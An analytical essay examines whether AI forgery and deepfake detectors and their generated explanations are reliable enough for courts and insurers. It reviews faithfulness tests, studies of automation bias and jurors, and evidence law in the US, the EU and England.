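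A program also compared 500 written explanations with the contributions and found no invented inputs or reversed directions. But the two model judges hardly agreed on which explanations were bad. The published agreement figures imply that, of the 454 explanations both judges assessed, one rejected 25 and the other rejected 7, and they both rejected only 2.

The method assumes that an input's calculated contribution is a good guide to how the score would change without that input. NOTAI.AI lets users subtract a contribution and see the adjusted score. For example, a score of 0.97 has log-odds of 3.48, and subtracting a contribution of 2 leaves 1.48, which is a score of 0.81. But the tool does not rerun the detector, so the adjusted score does not account for how the inputs affect one another. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues warn users not to treat it as a prediction. A real test would change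 the text, recalculate all 22 inputs and rerun the detector. Changing one input at a time would still be hard, since replacing long words with short ones also makes a text easier to read.

Faithful explanations of this kind can also leave out the underlying reason. The second most influential input on average is the score from a separate neural network. An explanation that cites this score may be entirely correct, but the reader learns only that another detector classified the text as machine-made.

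### Training that disturbs the evidence

Jing and colleagues try to make the detector less dependent on a few pieces of evidence. During training, their program estimates which patches of a face the detector relies on most and disturbs those patches most often, by multiplying the detector's internal values for them by random numbers close to 1. They then train a language model to write verdicts and explanations from the detector's representation of the image.

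On one of three collections that the detector had not trained on, noise, compression and similar damage lowered its average score by 7.4 points, compared with 8.9 for an ordinary version. The score runs from 50 for guessing to 100 for perfect. The improvement was smaller on the other two collections. In a separate comparison on undamaged images, the ordinary version averaged 89.5. Disturbing patches at random raised that to 90.5, and targeting the most important patches raised it only slightly more, to 90.8.

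When people ranked four models' written explanations of 100 images, this system had the best average rank, at 1.74, and the next best had 2.53. But this system's verdicts were right 71% of the time, while the other models' were right only about 31% of the time, so the ranking may partly reflect the accuracy of the verdicts.

All of this tests whether the detector is robust and whether people like its explanations, but the link between its verdicts and those explanations remains an assumption. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that nothing ties the written reasons to the patches behind the verdict, so good explanations are not necessarily faithful. The training could still make faithfulness tests easier to interpret, because a detector trained on slightly disturbed patches should react less strangely when a tester disturbs them.

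Developers can also train reasoning models directly to be more faithful, for example by rewarding reasoning that affects the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that each of these methods improves a substitute measure of faithfulness, and that the gains may not carry over to other tests. A vendor who trains a model on hint tests would therefore need to show results on a different kind of test.

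### Detectors that use only named features

A more drastic remedy is to restrict the detector to features that a person can name and measure. The detector then cannot base its verdict on a compression trace that is not one of those features. Anyone can recalculate the features, change one and see whether the verdict changes.

NOTAI.AI gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost by making a system more explainable. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested a version that used only the 15 measures of style and readability. The published figures imply that this version wrongly flagged about 17.8% of the human-written texts, compared with 5.3% for the full system. The F1 score changed much less, from 0.969 to 0.917. A university might reasonably prefer the full system to reduce false accusations, even though it is less explainable. This is only one text detector, and the loss of accuracy for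 receipts could be larger or smaller.

Some questions allow a stricter version of this approach. Young describes a method by Lyu and co-workers in which a model translates a question into a program and a computer runs the program to get the answer, so the answer has to depend on the program. A receipt checker could add up the items this way and report that the receipt's total is wrong, and the sum would be the real reason for the verdict. The model could still misread a digit when it writes the program.

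Restricting the inputs also relies on each feature measuring what its name suggests. If compression blurs the driver's photograph, a font-comparison program may report two fonts where there is only one. The detector would then cite the font, and its explanation would pass a test that changed only the font measurement, because the verdict would depend on that measurement. But compression would have caused the wrong measurement, so a tester has to edit the photograph as well as the numbers calculated from it.

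## Does a court need the explanation, and what does it do to those who hear it?

A court could avoid having to test explanations by ignoring them. The argument for this is that a judge or juror needs to know how likely the AI system's verdict is to be right. Black-box tests measure the system's error rates, which together with the base rate give that likelihood. On this view, explanations add nothing and may mislead.

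Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, defend a broader version of this argument for neural networks that compare faces or voices. People sensibly act on a weather forecast without understanding meteorology, because they have reason to think the forecasters' methods are reliable. Similarly, an expert may believe a network's output without being able to explain it, provided there is good evidence that the whole process is reliable.

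Durán and colleagues treat accuracy as only part of that evidence. They discuss a 2016 study by Wu and Zhang, whose network sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. Most people would still not believe its verdict on a stranger, and an explanation would not help. The explanation could be based on the distance between the eyes or the curve of the nose, but no scientific theory connects those features with crime.

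They therefore also look for scientific grounds, such as knowing that voices contain identifying information, and social grounds, such as a consensus among specialists and the use of certified practitioners. They expect judges and jurors to rely mostly on the social grounds. Relying on social grounds is the weakest part of their case, because PCAST refused to accept experience and certification in place of error rates, and bite-mark comparison also had experienced practitioners.

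### What an error rate leaves out

An average error rate may not fit the item in dispute. Suppose a detector of forged receipts wrongly flags 9 of 900 genuine scans and 11 of 100 genuine screenshots, and catches 95% of forgeries of both kinds. The overall false positive rate is 2% (20 of 1,000), which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 47.5. But the ratio is 95 for a scan and less than 9 for a screenshot, so 47.5 is badly wrong for both.

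Defenders of error rates can answer that the tester should measure them separately for each kind of item. Forensic voice comparison already works roughly like this. The practitioner collects recordings of known speakers made under the conditions of the case, calibrates the system on some of them and measures its performance on the rest. However, the practitioner has to know which conditions matter. Durán and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood ratio is meaningless if the practitioner overlooks a relevant one.

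An explanation can reveal a condition that testing overlooked, but only if the explanation is faithful. A well-known image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone who knew this would see that the classifier might fail on a husky photographed in snow. Similarly, an insurer told that a verdict rested on the font can check whether the test collection included any tills that print in two fonts.

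A party also needs something specific to contest. The driver can do little with a 2% error rate on genuine receipts, but can answer a claim about a font by fetching another receipt from the same till. An unfaithful explanation is worse than none here, because the driver may spend time and money refuting a reason that played no part in the verdict. Access to the system would be a better basis for a challenge, since the driver's expert could change the receipt and run the system again. Such access is realistic in a murder trial but unlikely in a dispute about a bumper.

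Sometimes the stated reason is useful even if it is unfaithful. If the digits are in a different font, a document examiner can inspect them, compare them with other receipts and testify about them. The system has then only provided a lead, so the court doesn't have to trust it. But if the detector did respond to the font, a juror who treats the verdict and the mismatch as separate evidence counts the font twice.

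So reasons do add something, but nearly all the ways they help require them to be grounded, and several also require them to be faithful.

### Should courts accept only interpretable systems?

The opposite position is that when someone's liberty is at stake, courts should use only systems whose workings people can follow. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) makes the related argument that when generative AI is used in legal work, invented content hides how the system reached its output, and fluent writing makes professionals less likely to question it. Legal guarantees of explanation and human oversight may then have no effect in practice. One of the examples is Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, who in July 2025 withdrew an opinion that contained fabricated quotations and misdescribed rulings.

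This is a good argument against relying on generated reasons, but a weaker one against opaque detectors, because interpretable detectors may make more mistakes. Out of 1,000 honest writers, the more interpretable version of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' text detector, which is restricted to style and readability, would accuse about 178, and the full version 53. Even if nobody could successfully challenge the full version, the simpler one would leave more people wrongly accused unless its openness let at least 125 of the 178 clear themselves. That might happen where the accused have good lawyers and plenty of time, but it seems unlikely for students or insurance customers.

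Defenders of opaque systems also reply that courts already accept experts who can't fully report why they reached a conclusion. Strong psychological evidence supports this. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by its quality and denied that position had mattered. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites their work as evidence that bias operates outside awareness. It also describes an experiment by Bressan and Dal Martello, in which people rated how much adults and children looked alike. Being told that a pair were related affected the ratings more than whether they actually were related.

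The reply shows that it would be unfair to demand a complete account of a machine's reasons when no human expert can give one, but it doesn't show that courts should settle for an incomplete account from either. PCAST, for example, demanded black-box studies of human examiners. A human expert also testifies under oath, answers questions and can lose a career over a false statement. A machine has none of those incentives, but a tester can change one detail of a receipt and run the same detector again, which tests its reasons better than cross-examination tests a person's.

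### Admit the score and test the narrative

A fairly natural middle position is for the court to hear the validated score or verdict, with error rates measured on similar items. It would hear the generated narrative only if someone had tested that separately.

A black-box study tests only the verdicts, so admitting the narrative along with the score would give the narrative credibility that the study supports only for the score.

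The parties can still see the narrative if it is excluded from the trial. The driver's expert might find that the cited mismatch does not exist, or that it points to a kind of till missing from the tests. Either finding would help the driver. The insurer could therefore hand over the full output, while the fact-finder hears only about evidence that a person has confirmed.

Whether exclusion is worthwhile depends partly on how explanations affect people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the term "utility" for whether an explanation helps users achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. An explanation may be plausible and still not help them do so.

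### Do explanations help people reject wrong verdicts?

The most relevant recent experiment is about fact-checking. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims, for instance that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, then chose to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third read neither.

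| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Usefulness of the explanation when the verdict was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| People who opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in acceptance between the groups were not statistically significant. The reasons did not reliably help people to catch the system's mistakes, although people who read reasons for the verdict rated them more useful than the control group rated a bare restatement of it. (The reasons always supported the system's verdict, so a wrong verdict came with a fluent argument for it.)

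Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not increase reliance on wrong answers when people can also see the evidence, which is plausible but not firmly established. People who read reasons for the verdict accepted 109 of 276 wrong verdicts, compared with 98 of 276 in the group without reasons. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from a 4-percentage-point decrease to a 12-point increase in the share of wrong verdicts accepted.

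The last row of the table is more worrying for forensic use, because people who received reasons were much less likely to read all the documents. This did little measurable harm here, perhaps because the documents were short, readable and one click away. In earlier studies, where the sources were behind external links, people opened them only 10% to 28% of the time. A claims handler who receives a paragraph about compression traces has nothing comparable to open, unless the system supplies the map and the handler can read it.

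Explanations don't necessarily help trained professionals. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study of dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer and found that they did no better with the AI's advice and explanations than with the advice alone.

Developers more often measure whether people like an explanation. In a study by Kuckreja and colleagues, participants preferred the explanations from the researchers' system 70% of the time, judging them on faithfulness, groundedness and usefulness. But people can't judge faithfulness just by reading an explanation, and the result doesn't show that the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

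### Too much deference, or too little?

Automation bias is a person's tendency to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong. The best forensic evidence for it comes from examiners' use of fingerprint databases, which return a list of candidates ranked by similarity. In 2012, Itiel Dror and co-workers slipped 3,680 lists, containing 55,200 comparisons, into the normal casework of 23 examiners, after changing the position of the matching print. Examiners missed the match more often in some positions than in others. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, even when the true match appeared further down.

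A score seems to have a similar but weaker effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, 149 members of the public compared a robber's picture with pictures of three innocent men. The researchers had randomly assigned the men computer scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants gave the man with the top score an average similarity rating of 4.2 and the man with the lowest score 3.2. But they picked each man as the robber about equally often, regardless of score.

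In routine administration, officials can appear to defer to software almost completely. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures for RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Such a low rate of disagreement is poor evidence that officials review the results carefully, but it doesn't prove automation bias, because they may have been agreeing mostly with correct low-risk ratings.

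People can also trust a machine too little, particularly when it accuses somebody. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were true. Many were about accidents or operations that the writer might have lied about to get more money from an insurer. Each statement came with the judgement of a fictitious AI lie detector, whose accuracy was 89% for one group and 54% for the other.

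With the accurate detector, participants moved its accusations an average of 17 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale, but moved its "truthful" verdicts only 3 points the other way. The detector alone had a 90% chance of rating a random lie as more suspicious than a random true statement, and participants' adjustments lowered this to 76%. With the poor detector, their adjustments made no significant difference.

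Loconte and colleagues also report that people's judgements differed more from the detector's when the detector was more confident. Some of this is arithmetic, because someone who always answers near the middle of the scale will be further from an extreme judgement than from a mild one. The loss of accuracy is therefore the firmer result.

These findings don't really conflict, because the officials had a rating to confirm or change, while the participants in the lie-detection study gave their own answer on a slider and faced no consequences. An insurer has to measure how its staff respond to both wrong and right verdicts, because it can't assume either that they will correct the system's errors or that they will defer to it.

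### Jurors

The middle position assumes that jurors can use a validated score sensibly, and the evidence for that is not encouraging. The National Institute of Justice summarises experiments by Schweitzer in which a forensic expert's experience seemed to influence mock jurors more than the scientific validation of the method, although it did not seem to change their verdicts. If jurors react to an AI system the same way, a vendor's claim that its system has processed a million documents might impress them more than a properly measured false positive rate.

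Jurors may not register the strength of the evidence either. CSAFE's *Project IMPL* describes a study by Garrett and co-workers, who varied how an expert expressed a match. Conviction rates did not differ significantly between the plain word "match" and either the strongest or the weakest statement of probability. Jurors thought the defendant significantly less likely to have committed the crime when the likelihood ratio was 10 than when it was a million, but their estimates for 10 and 10,000 did not differ significantly, despite the thousandfold difference in the strength of the evidence. Keeping the narrative out removes one source of error, but the court still has to explain the number.

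It is also unclear whether people give an opinion more weight because it comes from AI. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites a study in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. It also cites several studies in which people found automated decisions less acceptable.

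Mock trials could help answer these questions. Rogers and VanderPlas (2023) designed one about bullet evidence that varies whether the examiner used a matching algorithm, whether jurors see pictures and charts, and what the examiner concluded. A version for forgery detectors could give each juror a correct or incorrect verdict from the detector, with no reasons, true reasons, or fluent false ones. If false reasons raised the conviction rate as much as true ones, that would be a strong argument for keeping untested explanations out of court.

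### Before or after an independent look?

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see an AI system's assessment before or after making their own judgement. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants on witness testimony, with help from a supposed AI system that was right about the first two and wrong about the third. Over two experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it before judging. This is a reason for the reviewer to examine the receipt and record a conclusion before seeing the system's verdict.

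The drawback of an early commitment is that people tend to stick to it. In the ten collections of decisions that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. They mostly preferred their own opinion and weren't good at telling good advice from bad.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI judge each case independently. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, decides. They simulated this with more than 41,000 existing decisions from ten collections, including judgements of deepfake videos. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons in which the advice came with explanations.

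The arrangement was about 10 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. People and the AI often make mistakes on the same items, so the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The arrangement was still more accurate on average because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If the two accuracy differences stayed the same, it would be more accurate overall whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time.

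For an insurer, a false accusation is worse than a missed forgery, so average accuracy is the wrong target. The arrangement caught more of the positive cases in every collection, but it cleared more of the negative ones in only half of them. A stricter rule would be to refuse a claim only if the system and an independent reviewer both find the receipt forged. Suppose the system flags 2% of genuine receipts and 95% of forgeries, while the reviewer flags 20% of genuine receipts and 60% of forgeries. If their errors were independent, both would flag only 0.4% of genuine receipts, but also only 57% of forgeries. Their errors probably overlap, so the rule would protect honest customers less well than that.

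All of this assumes that the reviewer can tell a forgery from a genuine item. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) notes that people without structured training often perform close to chance at detecting deepfakes and tend to be overconfident. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people repeated errors and made new ones even after being told the right answers for specific clips. The three comparisons in which Berger and colleagues' arrangement did worse than explained advice all came from a collection of hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51.1% of the time. A reviewer who calls half of all forged receipts and half of all genuine ones "forged" adds no evidence by agreeing with the system, even if the reviewer examined the receipt independently.

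The reviewer should therefore do checks that people do well. For the driver's receipt, the reviewer should check the sums, ask the garage for its own copy and record the result before seeing the system's verdict. The explanation should come last, as a list of things to check, because a reviewer who reads about a font mismatch first is likely to look for one and may see it in digits that are merely blurred.

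## What do courts and regulators require today?

If the driver's dispute reached an American federal court, the judge would first decide whether an expert could testify about the receipt. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the principles and methods are reliable, and the opinion reliably applies them to the case.

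To assess reliability, judges usually start from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court suggested five questions:

- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Has the method gone through peer review and publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do standards control how people use it?
- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

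The Court meant the *Daubert* factors as guidance, and a judge may give some of them little weight. *Daubert* sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of studies, so a judge can admit a method that fails PCAST's criteria. Some states, including New York, use the older *Frye* test instead, which requires that the relevant scientific community generally accept the method.

A claim for a bumper would begin in a state court, because federal courts hear ordinary disputes between citizens of different states only when more than $75,000 is at stake. Most states model their evidence rules on the federal ones, but small-claims courts often relax them.

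### When no expert comes with the output

Rule 702 applies to "a witness", so if the insurer's expert relies on a detector, the judge can examine whether that reliance is sound. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that proposes changes to these rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) describes two ways AI output might avoid the judge's examination under Rule 702. A party could file the output with a certificate under Rule 902(13), which covers machine records, or call a witness who "pressed the button" and knows nothing about how the system works.

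The authenticity rules require much less than Rule 702. The insurer would need only enough evidence for a jury to find that the process gives accurate results, whereas under Rule 702 it would have to persuade the judge. The hearsay rule probably doesn't help either, because its usual remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

Some of the committee's members also doubted that an expert could always explain the system. In late 2024, Judge Richard Sullivan said there might be no witness who could explain how the machine learns, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. He added that the lack of such a witness would make the output unsuited to the traditional *Daubert* analysis, but not unreliable.

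### Proposed Rule 707

The committee proposed a new Rule 707. It would apply when a party offers "machine-generated" evidence without an expert and the same conclusion would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The output would then have to meet Rule 702's four requirements. In June 2025 the committee's parent body voted to publish the draft for comment. The Justice Department cast the only vote against, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025).

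The proposal was published in August 2025. According to the agenda book for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *May 7, 2026 Meeting* (2026), the committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments.

Supporters argued that parties should not be able to avoid scrutiny by replacing an expert with a machine. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* makes this argument on the ground that AI output often functions like expert testimony. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

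The Justice Department disagreed on both points. According to *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, the department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative future need. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the wording of Rule 702, which concerns what an expert witness may say.

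Another objection was that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supports the draft's goals but argues that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that parties would take the rule as permission to proceed without an expert. The Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right about the law, but a rule that sets out how to proceed without an expert could still make lawyers more likely to try.

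Commentators also disputed the drafting, and most found "machine-generated" too broad. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) packet included the objection that judges would have to translate terms written for human experts into the language of models and algorithms. Separate standards for machines would avoid that, but the same detector would then have to meet different tests depending on whether an expert was present.

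On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It had a redraft that its members preferred, with these main terms:

- **Reliability:** the party offering the output must establish the same four things as under Rule 702.
- **Expert:** that party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge may accept other proof only "in exceptional circumstances".
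- **Notice:** the other side must receive reasonable notice and a fair chance to respond.
- **Definition:** artificial intelligence is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

The draft note to judges goes further than the rule by telling them to ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. It also covers whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system and what access the opposing party has to it. For the driver, access might mean running the detector on other receipts from the same till.

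The committee wanted technology experts to review the redraft before it went out for comment again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

Experts spoke at a symposium in October. Corporate defence lawyers proposed questions for it in Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, including whether Rule 707 was needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on litigators, the pace of the technology and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee met on 15 October 2026, and the rule remains a draft.

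### A separate draft for alleged deepfakes

The October meeting also concerned draft Rule 901(c), which covers items that one side presents as genuine and the other calls an AI fabrication, such as the receipt. Rule 707 instead covers output that everyone knows came from AI, such as the detector's verdict on the receipt.

Today, a party can authenticate an item with enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Draft 901(c) would raise that standard if the challenger first presents enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item, at least in part. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

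A detector's flag might satisfy the first step, depending on the base rate. At the hypothetical insurer, a flagged claim had a 32% chance of being fraudulent when claims were unselected, and a 92% chance when staff already suspected them. At 32%, no reasonable person could find fabrication from the flag alone. A judge who heard only the detector's accuracy could easily miss this difference.

At the second step, the driver might offer another detector's "genuine" verdict, but that could be very weak evidence because some detectors classify many fakes as genuine. The garage's own copy of the receipt would be better evidence. The draft might not apply to the driver at all, because someone who changes a total in an ordinary editing program has not used generative AI. The committee has asked for advice on whether the draft should cover all AI.

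The committee sees no need for Rule 901(c) yet but is keeping a draft ready. It relied partly on a Federal Judicial Center survey. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges surveyed (1.6%) had faced a deepfake challenge, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford has argued since 2020 that courts already have the tools they need (talk summarised by Starling Lab, 2026).

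The survey is good evidence that federal judges rarely hear such challenges, but it would miss any deepfakes that nobody suspected. It also leaves out state courts, which hear most ordinary disputes over housing, injuries and insurance.

In one of the first known instances of deepfake evidence in court, California state judge Victoria Kolakowski dismissed a housing case after concluding that a witness video was fake. She noticed a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and repetitive twitching, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm*. Anyone who watched the video could check for these flaws, but a better fake would not have had them.

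### How judges have treated algorithmic evidence

The DNA program TrueAllele has the longest record in court. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a murder conviction that rested partly on its results. The trial judge had refused to order disclosure of the source code but had held a hearing and found that specialists generally accepted the program. The high court found no violation of the defendant's right to confront witnesses because the defence had cross-examined the developer, Mark Perlin.

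By contrast, in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code to the defence, under a protective order, so that defence experts could examine the program before the judge ruled on its reliability. The driver's expert would learn more about a neural detector from running it than from reading its source code.

In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a judge in Washington State excluded a phone video that the defence in a murder case had enhanced with AI. The program added detail the camera had not recorded. The judge found that forensic video analysts had not accepted the technique, and objected to its "opaque methods". The program enhanced video rather than giving a verdict on it, but the objection would apply equally to an explainer that adds convincing details to its account of a receipt.

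In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a trust, a New York judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that courts should hold a hearing before admitting it. An expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot but couldn't recall what he had typed or explain how Copilot worked. The judge put one investment question to Copilot on three computers and got three different answers, all between about $948,000 and $951,000. A similarly small variation in a forensic detector's score could change its verdict if the score is close to the threshold between "genuine" and "forged".

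A school's use of AI detectors came before a federal judge in Massachusetts in *Harris v. Adams* (2024). A teacher had investigated a history project after the plagiarism service Turnitin flagged it as AI-generated. The document's revision history showed about 52 minutes of work, against seven to nine hours for other students, and some of the cited books did not exist. The judge refused to order the school to lift the punishment while the case continued. The case gives little guidance on whether a flag alone would have been enough, because the other evidence was much stronger.

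None of these cases tested a generated explanation of a forensic verdict. The judges asked whether specialists accepted the method, whether its results were repeatable and whether someone could be held accountable for it. An insurer's system could meet all three criteria and still give the wrong reason for its verdict.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that law-enforcement authorities use "to evaluate the reliability of evidence" while investigating or prosecuting crimes, which would normally cover a forgery detector intended for police work. The list also includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts, and AI that detects prohibited behaviour by students during tests.

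The insurer's receipt checker is probably not on the list, because the entry for insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The Act's exception for detecting financial fraud applies only to a separate entry, on credit scoring. The same detector, examining the same receipt, could therefore be subject to strict duties when the police use it but not when the insurer does.

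The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs, use suitable data and tell users how accurate the system is. They must also design the system so that a person can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Whoever used the system, not its developer, must provide the explanations.

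The EU AI Act's duties for listed high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a police force can use a forgery detector without meeting these duties. Each member state's ordinary criminal procedure still governs what evidence its courts accept.

### England and Wales

England and Wales regulate forensic methods more directly. The regulator's statutory code of practice, issued under the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021, took effect in October 2023. For the activities the code covers, a forensic provider must decide what a method has to achieve, set criteria for passing, test the method on suitable material and record its limits. A provider that adopts a method validated elsewhere must show that the method also works when its own staff use it.

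A court may take a breach of the code into account, but a breach is not an offence and doesn't automatically exclude evidence. The code covers only listed activities, so whether it applies to a forgery detector depends on who uses the detector and for what.

The judge's own screening is lighter than under Rule 702, although the Criminal Practice Directions recommend similar questions, including whether the expert's methods are valid and whether the opinion properly accounts for the margin of uncertainty in the results.

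Since 1999, English criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which gives machine evidence an advantage when it is presented without an expert. The Post Office scandal showed the danger of this presumption, because hundreds of branch managers were convicted with the help of figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. In 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. The presumption suits AI detectors particularly badly, since a detector can work as designed and still flag 2% of genuine receipts.

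### Private fraud decisions

Most disputed receipts never reach a court, and no judge screens the evidence before an insurer refuses to pay. In the United States, state insurance law governs the refusal. Most states have adopted some version of a model act from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a body of state regulators. The act forbids insurers to refuse claims without a reasonable investigation and requires them to give "a reasonable and accurate explanation of the basis" for a refusal.

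Claimants can receive less explanation when an insurer suspects fraud. California's regulations require insurers to state the factual and legal bases for refusing a claim, but do not require them to disclose information that would alert claimants to a fraud investigation. Withholding this information is sensible during an investigation, but an honest customer may not learn that a detector flagged a repair receipt until it is too late to get another from the garage.

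The NAIC also published a model bulletin on AI in 2023, which many states have adopted. Under it, insurers should have a written programme for governing AI, including in fraud detection, and should oversee their vendors. The bulletin does not set a maximum false positive rate.

A customer can sue afterwards, and in many states an insurer that refused a claim without a reasonable basis may owe extra damages. The court would ask whether the insurer acted reasonably, so even a wrong verdict from a well-tested detector might help the insurer defend itself, particularly if a person had also examined the receipt.

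British insurers must handle claims promptly and fairly and may not reject them unreasonably. A customer can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable and generally expects an insurer alleging fraud to prove it. For a claim over a damaged bumper, complaining to the ombudsman is probably a more realistic remedy than relying on any rule of evidence.

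Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. When such a decision is allowed, for instance because a contract requires it, the person affected can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Britain relaxed its version in 2025 but kept those safeguards.

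Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even when a claims handler signs the refusal. In its *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's fraud score could count as an automated decision if the insurer nearly always followed it.

### Does any rule require the true reason?

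Rule 702 comes close to requiring grounding (the evidence cited in an explanation exists) but not faithfulness (the explanation reflects what the system relied on). Under *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), a judge may exclude an opinion that is connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. Suppose an expert's opinion rests on a detector's report of a font mismatch. If the mismatch does not exist, the judge can exclude the opinion. If the mismatch exists but the detector was responding to compression, the data still appear to support the opinion.

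The redraft of Rule 707 would give judges more grounds to demand separate tests of the explainer, because an explanation offered as evidence would have to be the product of reliable methods. That is an interpretation, though, and the only question in the draft note is whether the opponent knows how and why "the process works". An account of how a detector learned from a million receipts could answer that question without identifying what caused a particular verdict.

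The note also says that when nobody can explain how a system reached a result, a judge should usually find its method unproven. An expert may overcome this by describing the training and showing a low error rate in validation studies. Allowing that evidence is sound, but the default against unexplained results creates an awkward incentive. A vendor with an opaque detector could attach a language model that writes reasons, and a judge might mistake the system for an explainable one.

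Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't settle the matter either. The police could explain the detector's role in the decision by truthfully telling a suspect that it flagged the receipt and that an officer relied on the flag, without explaining what the detector responded to.

The GDPR goes further. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It suggested that a company might explain how far a change in the data would have changed the result, which is close to the test of editing a receipt and running the detector again. The right covers only automated decisions about personal data, and a company can ask a court or regulator to weigh it against trade secrets.

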